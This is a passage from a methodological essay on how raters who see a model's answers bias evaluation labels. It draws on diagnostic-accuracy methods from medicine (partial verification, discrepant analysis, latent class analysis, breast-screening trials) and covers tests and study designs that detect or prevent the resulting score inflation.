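By this measure, exposed answers were better than blind ones, so a developer who wanted good example answers for training would have had reason to let doctors edit a model's drafts. But if the edited replies were used as an answer key, they would favour the model that wrote the drafts, as in the experiment with parsers. The problem would grow as models improved. If doctors had little left to correct, their edited replies would be nearly the model's own, and a score against them would mostly measure resemblance to that model. HealthBench avoids this particular problem by scoring replies against criteria, so a reply can do well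 without resembling anyone's draft.

The comparison with unaided doctors also has weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chatbot-style answers, so their low scores may partly reflect the unfamiliar format. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models that outscored the doctors, and it graded the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors' gradings about as often as doctors agreed with each other, but its grading could still be biased toward answers written in its own style.

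### When only some cases receive the reference standard

Expert labels are expensive, so many studies obtain them for only some cases. Medical researchers call this *partial verification*. It does little harm if the labels are missing at random. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a malaria study that lost a few blood samples, which made its estimates less precise but not biased. Estimates become biased when the result of the test being evaluated influences which patients receive the reference standard.

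A SPECT scan shows how well blood reaches the heart muscle. To confirm that a patient has narrowed coronary arteries, doctors use angiography, an X-ray taken after injecting dye into the arteries. In *Effects of adjustment for referral bias on the sensitivity and specificity*, Miller, Hodge and colleagues (2002) examined how the scan's result affected who had angiography, and how this affected the scan's apparent accuracy. Of the 14,273 patients scanned over ten years, only 1,853 (13%) had angiography within three months.

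Doctors have little reason to order an invasive test after a normal scan, so most of the disease that the scan missed was left out of the calculation. This made the scan's sensitivity look too high. Most healthy patients with normal scans were left out too, which made its specificity look too low. Pavlou and colleagues report that correction lowered the sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised the specificity from 13% to 67%.

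The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, weights each verified patient by one divided by the share of similar patients who were verified. The conference abstract *Referral Bias in the Diagnostic Performance of Exercise Testing with Imaging* reports that, in ten studies of 16,799 patients, doctors referred 2.3% of patients for an invasive heart examination after a normal exercise test and 30.2% after an abnormal one. Under the correction, a verified patient with a normal test therefore stands for about 43 patients, and one with an abnormal test for about 3.3.

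Exercise tests that used ultrasound had an uncorrected sensitivity of 85%. Out of 100 verified patients with heart disease, 85 would have had an abnormal test and 15 a normal one. After weighting, the 85 represent about 281 patients and the 15 about 652, so the test detected only 281 of 933, or 30%. The same calculation raises specificity from 77% to 98%. The published corrections used a more detailed calculation and gave a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 99%.

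The diagnostic odds ratio does not reveal this bias. The weights multiply each row of the two-by-two table by a constant, and the constants cancel in the ratio. In the ultrasound example, the ratio is about 19 both before and after weighting, although sensitivity falls by more than half. This probably explains why the two large comparisons of published studies found relative ratios of only 1.0 and 1.1 for partial verification.

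The correction assumes that the verified patients with normal tests had heart disease as often as the unverified ones. Doctors probably referred the patients whose symptoms worried them most, so the verified group may have been sicker. In that case, the correction overestimates how much disease the test missed, and the true sensitivity is higher than 33%. Naaktgeboren and colleagues explain that researchers can include symptoms and other test results in the correction, but only if they have recorded whatever influenced the decision to verify.

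Choosing at random which cases to verify is more reliable. Naaktgeboren and colleagues describe a cervical cancer study in which only a random sample of the women with normal results had a further examination and biopsies. Because these women were chosen at random, they represented the others with normal results, and the researchers didn't need to guess why some had been verified.

AI developers face the same problem when they have experts check the messages that a model flags as abusive but very few of the others. The checks show how many flagged messages were abusive but not how much abuse the model missed, so a sensitivity calculated from the checked messages alone will be too high.

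### Rechecking only the disagreements

Sometimes every case has a label, but researchers know that some of the labels are wrong. They may recheck the cases where the index test and the label disagree, since at least one must be mistaken. In its 2007 statistical guidance on studies of diagnostic tests, the US FDA calls this *discrepant resolution*, another name for discrepant analysis, and advises against using it to calculate accuracy.

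In the FDA's example, 220 patients receive both a new test and an imperfect older one. The tests agree on 211 patients and disagree on nine. A perfect reference standard, applied to those nine, shows that the new test was right on eight and the older test on one. If the researchers correct the older test's results for those eight patients and change nothing else, the new test appears to be right on 219 of the 220.

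| | Before rechecking | After rechecking the nine disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

The new test was wrong on eight patients, and the recheck found one of these mistakes. On the other seven patients, the older test had made the same mistake, so the tests agreed and nobody rechecked them. Six of the seven had the disease, which is why sensitivity is the most inflated figure.

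Rechecking only the cases where the two tests disagree can raise measured agreement but never lower it, because the cases where they agree are left alone. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would make the new test look better. A perfect recheck shows which test is right more often when they disagree, but not how accurate either is overall.

Medical researchers argued over discrepant analysis in the 1990s, when laboratories were evaluating new DNA tests for chlamydia. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that many researchers had used the method and overestimated the tests' accuracy. Even perfect rechecking would not have removed the bias. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* later calculated the size of the bias and found that it is usually positive and varies predictably with the tests' accuracy.

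Rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree addresses a real problem, but it can make a new test look better than it is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. A new test finds 90 of them, an older test finds 70, neither raises false alarms, and their misses are independent. The new test finds 27 infections that the older one missed, and these count as false positives when the older test is the standard. The new test's specificity then appears to be 97%, and rechecking the disagreements corrects it to 100%. But both tests miss three infections, which are never rechecked, so the new test appears to find 90 of 97 infections, or 93%, instead of 90%.

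The three-point overstatement, which may seem acceptable in exchange for removing an equally large error in specificity, is that small only because the tests miss different patients. If badly taken samples caused both tests to miss nine of the same infections, the new test would appear to find 90 of 91, or 99%. The researchers could not detect this from the rechecked cases, which never include infections that both tests missed.

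### What rechecking does to contaminated labels

Discrepant analysis can't find mistakes that raters copy from the model, because it covers only items where the model and the label disagree.

The worked example has 1,000 yes-or-no items, a model that is right 80% of the time, and raters who are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. With blind labels, the model and the raters disagree on 260 items. The model is right on 80 of these and the raters on 180. A perfect recheck of the disagreements credits the model with the 80, raising its score from 74% to 82%. This is two points above its true accuracy because the 20 items on which the model and the raters made the same mistake are still counted as correct.

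If the raters saw the model's answers and adopted them 30% of the time, only 182 disagreements remain, and the model is right on 56 of them. Rechecking these disagreements raises its score from 81.8% to 87.4%. That score still counts 74 mistakes as correct because the raters share them with the model, including the original 20 and another 54 that the raters copied.

In general, the recheck finds a mistake by the model only if the label had already contradicted it:

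measured error rate = true error rate × share of the model's mistakes that the labels catch

At an adoption rate of 0.3, the labels catch 63% of the model's mistakes, so a true error rate of 20% appears as 12.6%. At 0.5, they catch 45%, and the same error rate appears as 9%. Reviewer accuracy doesn't affect this limit, because reviewers never see the other items.

Careless reviewers can raise the score further. If someone settled the 260 blind disagreements by tossing a coin, the model would gain credit for about 130 of them and score 87%, which is higher than its score after a perfect recheck because it was wrong in most of the disagreements. Reviewers who see the model's answer can also be influenced by it. If reviewers who would otherwise be right about every item adopt the model's answer 30% of the time, the model scores 87.4% even though the original labels are blind, the same score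 as when the original raters copied its answers.

The MT-Bench study described earlier had both problems. Raters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its judgement while they reconsidered, and raters who wrongly agreed with it had no chance to notice their mistake.

### Clean-ups of benchmarks

Developers correcting a benchmark's answer key may start with the items that a strong model got "wrong", because those include many of the faulty answers. This is discrepant analysis with the model as the index test, and it has two effects that are easy to confuse.

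The clean-up makes the answer key more accurate. In the worked example, the share of correct labels rises from 90% to 98% if the labels were blind, and from 87% to 92.6% if raters had adopted 30% of the model's answers. But every remaining wrong label repeats one of the model's own mistakes, so the remaining errors all favour the model that guided the clean-up.

Those errors count against other models. The next table adds the rival from the earlier example, which is right 84% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. Reviewers recheck only the items where the first model disagrees with the label, and their judgments are always right.

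| Labels | First model (true accuracy 80%) | Rival (true accuracy 84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, before the clean-up | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| Blind, after the clean-up | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| Adoption rate 0.3, before the clean-up | 81.8% | 75.2% |
| Adoption rate 0.3, after the clean-up | 87.4% | 79.0% |

The clean-up shrinks the rival's lead from 3.2 points to 0.6 when the labels are blind, even though nobody copied anything and the reviewers made no mistakes. With contaminated labels, the worse model already has a false lead of 6.6 points, and the clean-up widens it to 8.4.

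Reviewing the items that either model got "wrong" works much better. The scores become 80.3% and 84.3% with blind labels, and 81.2% and 85.2% with contaminated ones, so the rival regains its full four-point lead either way. But this method depends on the models making different mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same ones. A clean-up that relies on the models' disagreements will miss any error in the key that all the models share.

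The number of possible answers also affects how often a model and a blind rater make the same mistake by chance. Two independent mistakes always match on a yes-or-no question, but they rarely do on a question with many possible answers. A rater who copies the model, however, gives its exact answer regardless of how many options there are.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can therefore do little harm if the answer key is independent of the model and the questions are open-ended. For example, in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, matching 624 answers against a key wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, so the share counted as right was almost ten percentage points too low. If reviewers had rechecked only the rejected answers and made no mistakes, the 5 wrongly accepted answers would have remained, making the share less than one point too high.

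That reassurance depended on someone also checking the accepted answers, since a clean-up that covers only the rejected ones provides no such figure. Similarly, in *WhoSaidIt*, an expert mainly rechecked disagreements and so was unlikely to find labels that both the annotators and the language model had missed.

The FDA says that researchers must recheck at least some of the cases on which the test and the label agree to get an unbiased estimate of accuracy. In the example with an adoption rate of 0.3, the model and the contaminated labels agree on 818 items after copying, and 74 of those labels are wrong. If reviewers who couldn't see the model's answers checked a random 200 of the 818, they would find about 18 wrong labels. Each checked item represents about four, so the developer would estimate that roughly 74 of the 818 labels are wrong. Subtracting those items from the model's score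 of 87.4% would bring it back to 80%. The same weighting corrects for partial verification in heart scans. With a sample of 200, chance alone could move the estimate by about three points in either direction, so the corrected score would be imprecise, but it would no longer be biased towards the model.

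## How to detect contamination in a dataset

If a developer has only a model's yes-or-no answers and the labels of one rater who saw them, no calculation can recover the adoption rate, λ. Each item falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the answer and the label are yes or no. The four groups' shares add up to 100%, so only three of them are free to vary. The copying model has six unknowns: the share of items that are truly "yes", the evaluated model's sensitivity and specificity, the rater's own sensitivity and specificity, and λ.

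Very different situations can therefore produce the same file. Suppose half of 400 items are truly "yes", and the model and the rater agree on 164 "yes" items and 164 "no" items, or 82% of the total. The 72 disagreements split evenly. These counts fit a model that is right 80% of the time, a rater who is right 90% of the time and an adoption rate of 0.31. They fit equally well if both are right 90% of the time and the rater copied nothing.

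A second exposed rater raises the number of free proportions to seven and the number of unknowns to nine. With a third, there are 15 proportions and 12 unknowns, so the count no longer rules out a solution. But the calculation assumes that the raters make their own mistakes independently and copy at random, and raters tend to copy more on hard items, where they also make more mistakes.

### Latent class analysis

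Medical researchers face a similar problem when they have several imperfect tests and no reliable standard. *Latent class analysis* treats each patient's true condition as a hidden variable and estimates the disease rate, sensitivities and specificities that best explain how often each pattern of test results occurs. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains that three independent tests on one group of patients give seven free proportions, enough to estimate the seven unknowns. Two tests also suffice if researchers use them in two populations with different disease rates.

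A simple case shows how this can work without a known truth. Suppose half the items are truly "yes", each test is equally accurate on both kinds of item, and all errors are independent. If two tests have accuracies p₁ and p₂, their rate of agreement A₁₂ satisfies:

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three tests give three equations of this kind, which can be solved for the first test's accuracy:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

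The next table applies this formula to a model that is right 80% of the time and two raters who are each right 90% of the time.

| | Blind labels | Exposed labels, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's agreement with each rater | 74% | 81.8% |
| Raters' agreement with each other | 82% | 80.3% |
| Estimated accuracy of the model (true value 80%) | 80% | 91% |
| Estimated accuracy of each rater's labels | 90% (true value 90%) | 89% (true value 87%) |

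The method finds the correct accuracies when the labels are blind, but when they are exposed it wrongly estimates that the model is more accurate than the raters, because it assumes conditional independence and attributes the extra agreement to accuracy. The wrong solution reproduces every observed proportion exactly, so checking its fit to the data would not reveal the problem.

Additional tests make it possible to check how well the analysis fits the data, but the check can point to the wrong cause. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The usual analysis overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points. A common check for unexplained correlation identified the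 right pair in only 12.1% of datasets and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 64.9%. This happened because overestimating the correlated pair's accuracy accounted for their agreement but left the agreement between the other two unexplained.

Researchers can add terms for shared errors, but Lewis and Torgerson note that each term adds another unknown. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, cites studies in which models with different assumptions about shared errors all fitted the data well but gave different estimates of accuracy. A developer could instead supply an adoption rate from a similar project, but the result would depend heavily on that assumed rate.

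Latent class analysis can still be useful in medicine. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. But in the example with copying, treating the exposed labels as perfect gives an estimated model accuracy of 81.8%, much closer to the true 80% than the 91% from latent class analysis.

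### Why the usual signs of quality do not help

Showing raters the same suggestion can raise their agreement without improving their accuracy, even though developers often take agreement as evidence of good labels. Suppose two raters and a model are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The raters agree on 68% of items when they don't see the model's answers. If each adopts the model's answer half the time, they agree on 76%, but each is still right 80% of the time.

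*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) reports that people who saw a language model's explanations agreed more with the model's labels, and so with one another. But in the example with two raters who are right 90% of the time, agreement fell slightly because the model they copied was less accurate than they were.

Annotators' confidence is not a reliable sign of contamination either. An annotator may feel surer because a suggestion is correct or simply because it matches their answer. In New York, suggestions made annotators more confident without significantly changing their comprehension check results. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment in Boston, annotators with suggestions felt they understood the task better but were not significantly more confident in their answers.

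A reward model can also score well on contaminated labels, because developers often test it on comparisons from the same raters and software that supplied its training data. Suppose a reward model reproduces an AI judge's choices, which match 70% of blind human choices. If the raters behind the test data adopted the judge's choice 30% of the time and otherwise chose as they would have blind, the reward model will score 79%. Bad training labels may also have little effect on accuracy. In Wu's experiment, flipping a tenth of them lowered it by less than a point.

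### Five tests that work

To detect contamination, a developer needs information about what raters would have done without the model's answer, or with a different one.

| Test | Data needed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind relabelling | Exposed labels, and blind labels for a random sample of the same items | Inflation and the average adoption rate |
| Planted mistakes | Items with known answers, which some raters label with a wrong suggestion and others with none | The adoption rate for wrong answers |
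| Labels before and after exposure | Each rater's label before and after seeing the model's answer | The net change towards the model |
| Display threshold | Labels, the model's confidence on every item, and the cut-off for showing suggestions | The effect of a suggestion near the cut-off |
| Comparison with other models | Blind and exposed labels for the same items, and answers from models the raters did not see | The exposed model's advantage over the others |

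### Blind relabelling of a random sample

Suppose new raters label a random 400 items without seeing the model's answers. The model agrees with 74% of their labels and 82% of the existing labels, which came from raters who saw its answers, so exposure inflated its score by 8 points. The adoption rate is the share of would-be disagreements in which raters switch to the model's answer. The new raters disagreed with the model on 26% of items, so the estimated rate is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31.

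The uncertainty depends on how the two sets of labels overlap. The next table shows the overlap that the copying model predicts if the evaluated model is right 80% of the time and raters working alone are right 90% of the time.

| | Exposed label agrees with the model | Exposed label disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind label agrees with the model | 271 | 25 | 296 |
| Blind label disagrees | 57 | 47 | 104 |
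| Total | 328 | 72 | 400 |

The adoption rate is 1 − 72/104. The logarithm of that ratio has a standard error of √((57 + 25) / (104 × 72)), or about 0.105. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.44 for the adoption rate and 3.6 to 12.4 points for the inflation. Relabelling 1,600 items instead of 400 would narrow the interval for the adoption rate to about 0.23 to 0.38. If the blind and exposed labels covered different random samples of 400 items, the interval would widen to 0.10 to 0.47.

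Even a rough estimate can be useful. In the earlier comparison of two models, the worse one ranked higher once the adoption rate passed about 0.10. The whole interval from 0.15 to 0.44 is above that point, so a developer in that situation should not trust the ranking.

Raters often disagree even when neither has seen the model's answer, so the 57 items in the table include ordinary disagreements as well as contaminated labels. Ordinary disagreement also explains the 25 items where only the exposed label disagrees with the model. The difference of 32 items is the net effect of exposure, but nobody can tell which labels changed.

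The new raters should have the same skills, instructions and time as the original ones. If they are less careful, blind agreement will probably be too low and the adoption rate will look too high. The opposite happens if they secretly use AI. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which as many as 40% of crowdworkers used language models for a summarising task. If exposed raters adopt the model's answer 40% of the time and supposedly blind raters do so 20% of the time, the test will estimate an adoption rate of only 25%.

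Blind labels can also help correct the rest of a dataset. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared image labels from people who saw a proposed category with labels from people who did not. People who saw a proposal accepted it too readily. Labelling everything without proposals would have been very expensive, so the researchers tested methods that reduce the proposed category's share of the votes. This can improve the estimated share of votes for each category, but it doesn't recover what any individual annotator would have chosen without the proposal.

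### Planted mistakes

A developer can deliberately show some raters wrong suggestions, then compare how often these raters and blind raters give the suggested answers. If blind raters give them a fraction w₀ of the time and exposed raters a fraction w₁, the adoption rate for wrong answers is (w₁ − w₀) / (1 − w₀).

The blind group is essential because people make many of the same mistakes unaided. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen et al., 2025) asked experienced tutors and crowdworkers to judge whether tutors had praised students appropriately. The table covers items where the AI's label was wrong. The adoption rates are calculated assuming two possible answers per item.

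| | Errors without the AI's label | Errors with it | Estimated adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 51.6% | 66.0% | 0.30 |
| Crowdworkers | 53.6% | 75.5% | 0.47 |

Without the blind group, someone might conclude that tutors followed the AI's mistakes 66% of the time. When the AI gave written reasons instead of only a label, the estimated adoption rates rose to 0.48 for tutors and 0.56 for crowdworkers.

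In a more extreme example from Xu and colleagues, people who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted a wrong suggestion on 61% of the items the model got wrong. But they answered 24.6% of those items correctly, compared with 19.3% for people who saw no suggestions, so most of those who adopted a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong anyway.

Mistakes planted to test annotators have to resemble the model's real ones. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, participants caught most wrong digits but missed most figures that broke the counting rules, so a test that used only wrong digits would make annotators look more careful than they are. Too many planted mistakes could make annotators unusually suspicious.

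The instructions should match those of the real project too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when it saw a wrong earlier label, but did not fall measurably when its instructions included a warning. People may react differently, but a warning used only during the test could also hide the problem.

This test doesn't measure how often raters adopt correct answers, so it can't give the total inflation by itself. The developer also has to remove the planted items from the dataset afterwards.

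### Labels before and after exposure

If software records a rater's answer before and after showing the model's, the developer can count changes in both directions:

net adoption rate = (changes towards the model − changes away from it) / initial disagreements

Suppose a rater first disagrees with the model on 260 of 1,000 items, then changes 60 labels towards the model's and 8 away from them. The net adoption rate is 52 / 260, or 0.2. Reporting both counts matters because the net figure of 52 doesn't show that 68 labels changed.

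Raters who change their answers after seeing the model's suggestion might have changed some of them anyway, because people correct themselves when they get a second look. The developer can have a control group reconsider its answers without seeing a suggestion, then subtract that group's net change from the net change among raters who saw one. Raters may also give careless first answers if they expect help later, which would make the model's influence seem larger than it is.

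The result may not apply to raters who see the model's answer from the start. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first adopted fewer of the AI's findings than those who saw its output immediately. A low rate in this test is therefore weak evidence that labels from the usual interface are uncontaminated.

### A jump where suggestions begin

Some software shows a suggestion only when the model's confidence passes a cut-off. A developer can then compare labels on either side of the cut-off, as in the study of the radiologists' red triangles. Suppose raters choose the model's answer on 60% of items just below the cut-off and 72% just above it. The 12-point jump, divided by the 40% of items just below the cut-off on which raters don't choose the model's answer, implies an adoption rate of 0.12 / 0.40, or 0.3.

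The developer needs the model's answers and confidence scores for items on both sides of the cut-off. The estimate applies only near the cut-off, and raters may behave differently when the model is very confident. Raters may also learn that a missing suggestion means the model is unsure. They would then be less likely to choose the model's answer just below the cut-off, and the jump would exaggerate the difference from truly blind labels.

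The test also fails if something else changes at the cut-off. For example, a project might send all items below it to more experienced raters, and the difference in experience would cause part of the jump.

### Whether the exposed model gains more than others

The developer can score several models against blind labels, then against labels from raters who saw one model's output, and compare how much each model gains. If seeing the output made raters more accurate, most good models should score better against the new labels. If raters copied the output, the model that produced it should gain much more than the others.

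Berzak and colleagues collected the data for this comparison in both directions. The table shows how much each parser's score changes when the answer key is based on a parser's output instead of a person's analysis.

| Source of the new key | Turbo's gain | RBG's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Turbo's output | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| RBG's output | 2.1 points | 5.8 points |

When scored against the key based on its own output, each parser gained about four points more than the other did. The copying model also predicts the other parser's gain fairly well. Turbo's rise from 82.3% to 89.2% implies an adoption rate of 0.39. The two parsers gave the same analysis for 87.3% of words, so copying Turbo at that rate should raise RBG's score from 82.1% to about 84.1%, compared with its actual score of 84.9%.

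The four-point difference understates the total inflation if the models share mistakes, because labels that copy one model's mistakes then raise the other's score too. The test is therefore most sensitive when the comparison models differ greatly from the exposed one.

A small difference in gains can also arise without any copying. In the earlier example, replacing labels that are 90% accurate with perfect ones would add 6 points to the score of a model that is right 80% of the time, and 6.8 points to the score of one that is right 84% of the time. If the exposed model is also the more accurate one, a slightly larger gain is only weak evidence of copying.

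### Published datasets whose raters are out of reach

If a published dataset contains only the model's answers and one exposed label per item, a developer can only set limits on the adoption rate. With 82% exposed agreement, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.82. If the developer has good reason to think blind agreement would be at least 60%, the upper limit falls to 0.55.

Datasets with several labels per item can help identify individual raters who copied. Zhang and colleagues developed a method for this, which requires the developer to regenerate the model's answers. It groups items on which the model gave the same answer, then compares two raters within each group. It counts how often they give the same label to the same item, and subtracts how often one rater's label for an item matches the other's label for a different item.

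If both raters just copied the model, the two rates should be about equal and the score close to zero. If they used their own judgement, they should agree more often when rating the same item.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, after replacing up to a fifth of the raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4. Other simulated raters answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The method scored a real rater above a simulated one about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternative. On labels for toxic comments, its advantage was much smaller (91% against 89%). The Dawid–Skene method, a form of latent class analysis, became much less effective as the number of raters copying GPT-4 grew.

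These simulated raters copied every answer, whereas real ones usually copy only some. If every rater independently adopts the displayed answer 30% of the time, their expected score falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of its blind value. But the blind value is unknown, and ambiguous items can also lower the score. The method is therefore better at finding unusual raters within a dataset than at measuring how much a whole group copied. Its guarantees are also weaker for raters who form their own view and then decide when to follow the model, as many people do when shown suggestions.

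A dataset's records may allow other tests. If raters saw the model's answer only when its confidence score passed a cut-off, and the records include the scores and the cut-off, a developer can check whether the labels jump at that point. If the project switched to a new model partway through, the developer can check whether the labels began to follow the new model's answers at the same time. A sudden change would be evidence that the model influenced the labels, provided that the items, raters and instructions stayed the same.

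New raters can also relabel a random sample. If nobody copied the model and both groups of raters were similar, the model's answers should match the old and new labels about equally often on yes-or-no items where the two labels differ. In the 400-item example, the model's answer matches the old, exposed label on 57 of 82 such items, or 70%. Baltay and colleagues made a related comparison with knee X-rays, but the panel and the published labels differed on only 28 images, which were too few to rule out an even split, and many of those images had no clear answer.

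New raters' labels may differ from the original ones because the raters have different skills or interpret the categories differently. If the project also published labels from before it introduced suggestions, the new raters can label some of those items. Any difference on those items shows how much the two groups disagree without the model's influence, and the developer can subtract it from the difference on the exposed items.

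## Study designs that keep the model out of the labels

A developer who has not yet collected labels can prevent most contamination rather than detect it later. Most of the designs for doing this are already used in medical research, and the case for applying them to human feedback rests largely on analogy. This section lists them from strongest to weakest. The strongest tend to cost more and suit fewer tasks.

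### Outcomes that no rater decides

The safest reference standard is an event that nobody has to interpret, such as whether a program passes its tests or a forecast comes true. There is no labeler for the model's answer to influence, so this design removes both incorporation bias and review bias.

Labels based on tests or outcomes can still be wrong. A program can pass every test and still contain errors, and a person who writes the tests after reading the program may check only the cases it handles, so the tests should be written first. A model's decision can also prevent the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. If a moderation model deletes messages, users' complaints will reveal abuse it missed but not harmless messages it removed.

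Breast cancer screening has a similar problem. Women with suspicious mammograms have further tests, often including a biopsy, but those with clear ones have nothing to biopsy. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend using another measure of disease in such cases, commonly what happens to the patient later.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of almost 106,000 Swedish women. For half the women, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one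 is due. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | Screening with AI | Screening without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

If the researchers had counted only the cancers found at screening, both methods would have had a sensitivity of 100%. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, include cancers that screening missed and that rechecking the positive results could not have found. The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The difference in interval cancer rates could easily be due to chance, since their ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

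Later events are still an imperfect standard, because some interval cancers could not have been found at the screening. ecancer cites estimates that only 20% to 30% of them could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram. If 25% were visible, the sensitivity for cancers visible at screening would be about 94% with AI and 92% without. But deciding which ones were visible requires human judgement again. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and called 17% clear misses and 41% truly invisible. They knew that each woman had cancer, which probably made them more likely to judge that a cancer had been visible.

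The count also omits slow cancers that neither the screening nor the follow-up revealed. Every cancer found at screening counts as a success, even one that would never have harmed the woman. Detecting such cancers is called *overdiagnosis*, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites estimates of its frequency from about 10% to more than 50%.

This matters because the AI group had 65 more known cancers than the other group, a larger gap than chance would usually produce between randomly assigned groups. If none of the extra 65 would ever have caused harm, the sensitivity with AI would be 273 out of 355, or 77%, and its advantage would shrink from about seven percentage points to three. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the opposite view, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.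 That makes early detection plausible, but small cancers can also be harmless. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because cancers found early in the AI group should be missing from its later totals.

The trial also measured radiologists working with AI, so it can't give the accuracy of the AI alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI could send a case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

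The main drawback of waiting for outcomes is the delay. A developer who waited two years, as the Swedish researchers did, would often be learning about a model that nobody used any more.

### Answers written before the model's output

When no outcome settles the question, experts can write the answer key before anyone runs the model, so they can't copy its answers. A dated copy of the key lets outsiders check that it was written first. Evaluators can also use the same key for later models.

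Writing an answer usually takes longer than approving one, and a single expert may not be enough. Fogliato and colleagues used 40 X-rays, each labelled for 33 possible findings by 10 to 13 radiologists working independently. That required at least 13,200 judgements. Agreement among the radiologists was still weak, with a kappa of 0.44, though the researchers had deliberately favoured images on which radiologists disagreed.

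Extra raters remove much of the error that makes a model look worse than it is. In the worked example, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 74% against one blind rater who is right 90% of the time. If five such raters made mistakes independently, their majority would be right 99% of the time, and the model would score 79.5%. The labels would cost five times as much, and mistakes that the raters share with each other or with the model would remain.

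For open-ended questions, the answer key will also omit some good answers. Rechecking only the rejected answers is discrepant analysis, so reviewers need to check a random sample of the accepted ones too.

### Blind labels that raters cannot change

Labelling software can record and lock the rater's answer before showing the model's. The rater may then give a second answer, and the software keeps both. The developer can test the model against the first answers and train on the second ones if they turn out to be more accurate. When the task is to judge whether the model's answer is correct, the rater solves the problem and locks that solution before reading the model's.

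One objection is that raters who expect help will put less effort into the first answer. The knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues offers a test of this because its students also had a session without AI. Against the public labels, their first answers in the AI session were right 60.4% of the time, the same as their answers in the other session. Against the panel's labels, the figures were 79.3% in the AI session and 78.4% in the other. The students seem to have tried equally hard in both, though crowdworkers who earn a fixed amount per item have more reason to hurry.

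Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the students made the same mistakes in both sessions. A rater who sees the model's answer after every item may learn its patterns and apply them to the next item's "blind" label. To prevent this, raters can finish a whole batch before the software reveals any of the model's answers. The software must also withhold the raters' first answers from the model, which received them in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

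Locking in a first answer before seeing the AI's advice took the veterinary radiologists no measurable extra time. Other measures taken before people see AI advice, such as deliberately delaying it, have lengthened decisions in experiments that Fogliato and colleagues cite. For a test set, the developer can save time by never showing labelers the model's answer.

### Separate raters for training and testing

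A rater who has spent weeks correcting a model's suggestions may no longer give blind labels, even when the suggestions are hidden. Developers can avoid this by permanently assigning each rater to one of two groups. One group sees suggestions and produces training labels, while the other never sees them and labels only test items. Jain and colleagues similarly divided their raters when comparing ten versions of their fact-checking task, so that nobody took part in more than one.

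Separation doesn't remove the need for blind labelling, since a new rater can still copy a suggestion on the screen. Separation also requires enough qualified people for two groups. The veterinary company in the study by Fogliato and colleagues was already using its AI tool to help radiologists label new training data. Half of the 24 radiologists first selected for the experiment had worked on labelling images for machine learning. In a narrow speciality, a developer may struggle to find experts who have never worked with the model.

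Raters may also consult a chatbot on their own. Morabito and colleagues hid buttons on their web pages that only automated software would find. They also planted invisible keywords and later searched the conversation logs for those words. After a manual review, they removed and replaced ten participants. Such checks can catch a program that fills in the form, but not a person who types the question into a phone.

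### Evidence without a verdict

If unaided raters are too inaccurate, the developer can show them search results and quotations but hide the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, this helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, although the benefit faded as the raters gained practice.

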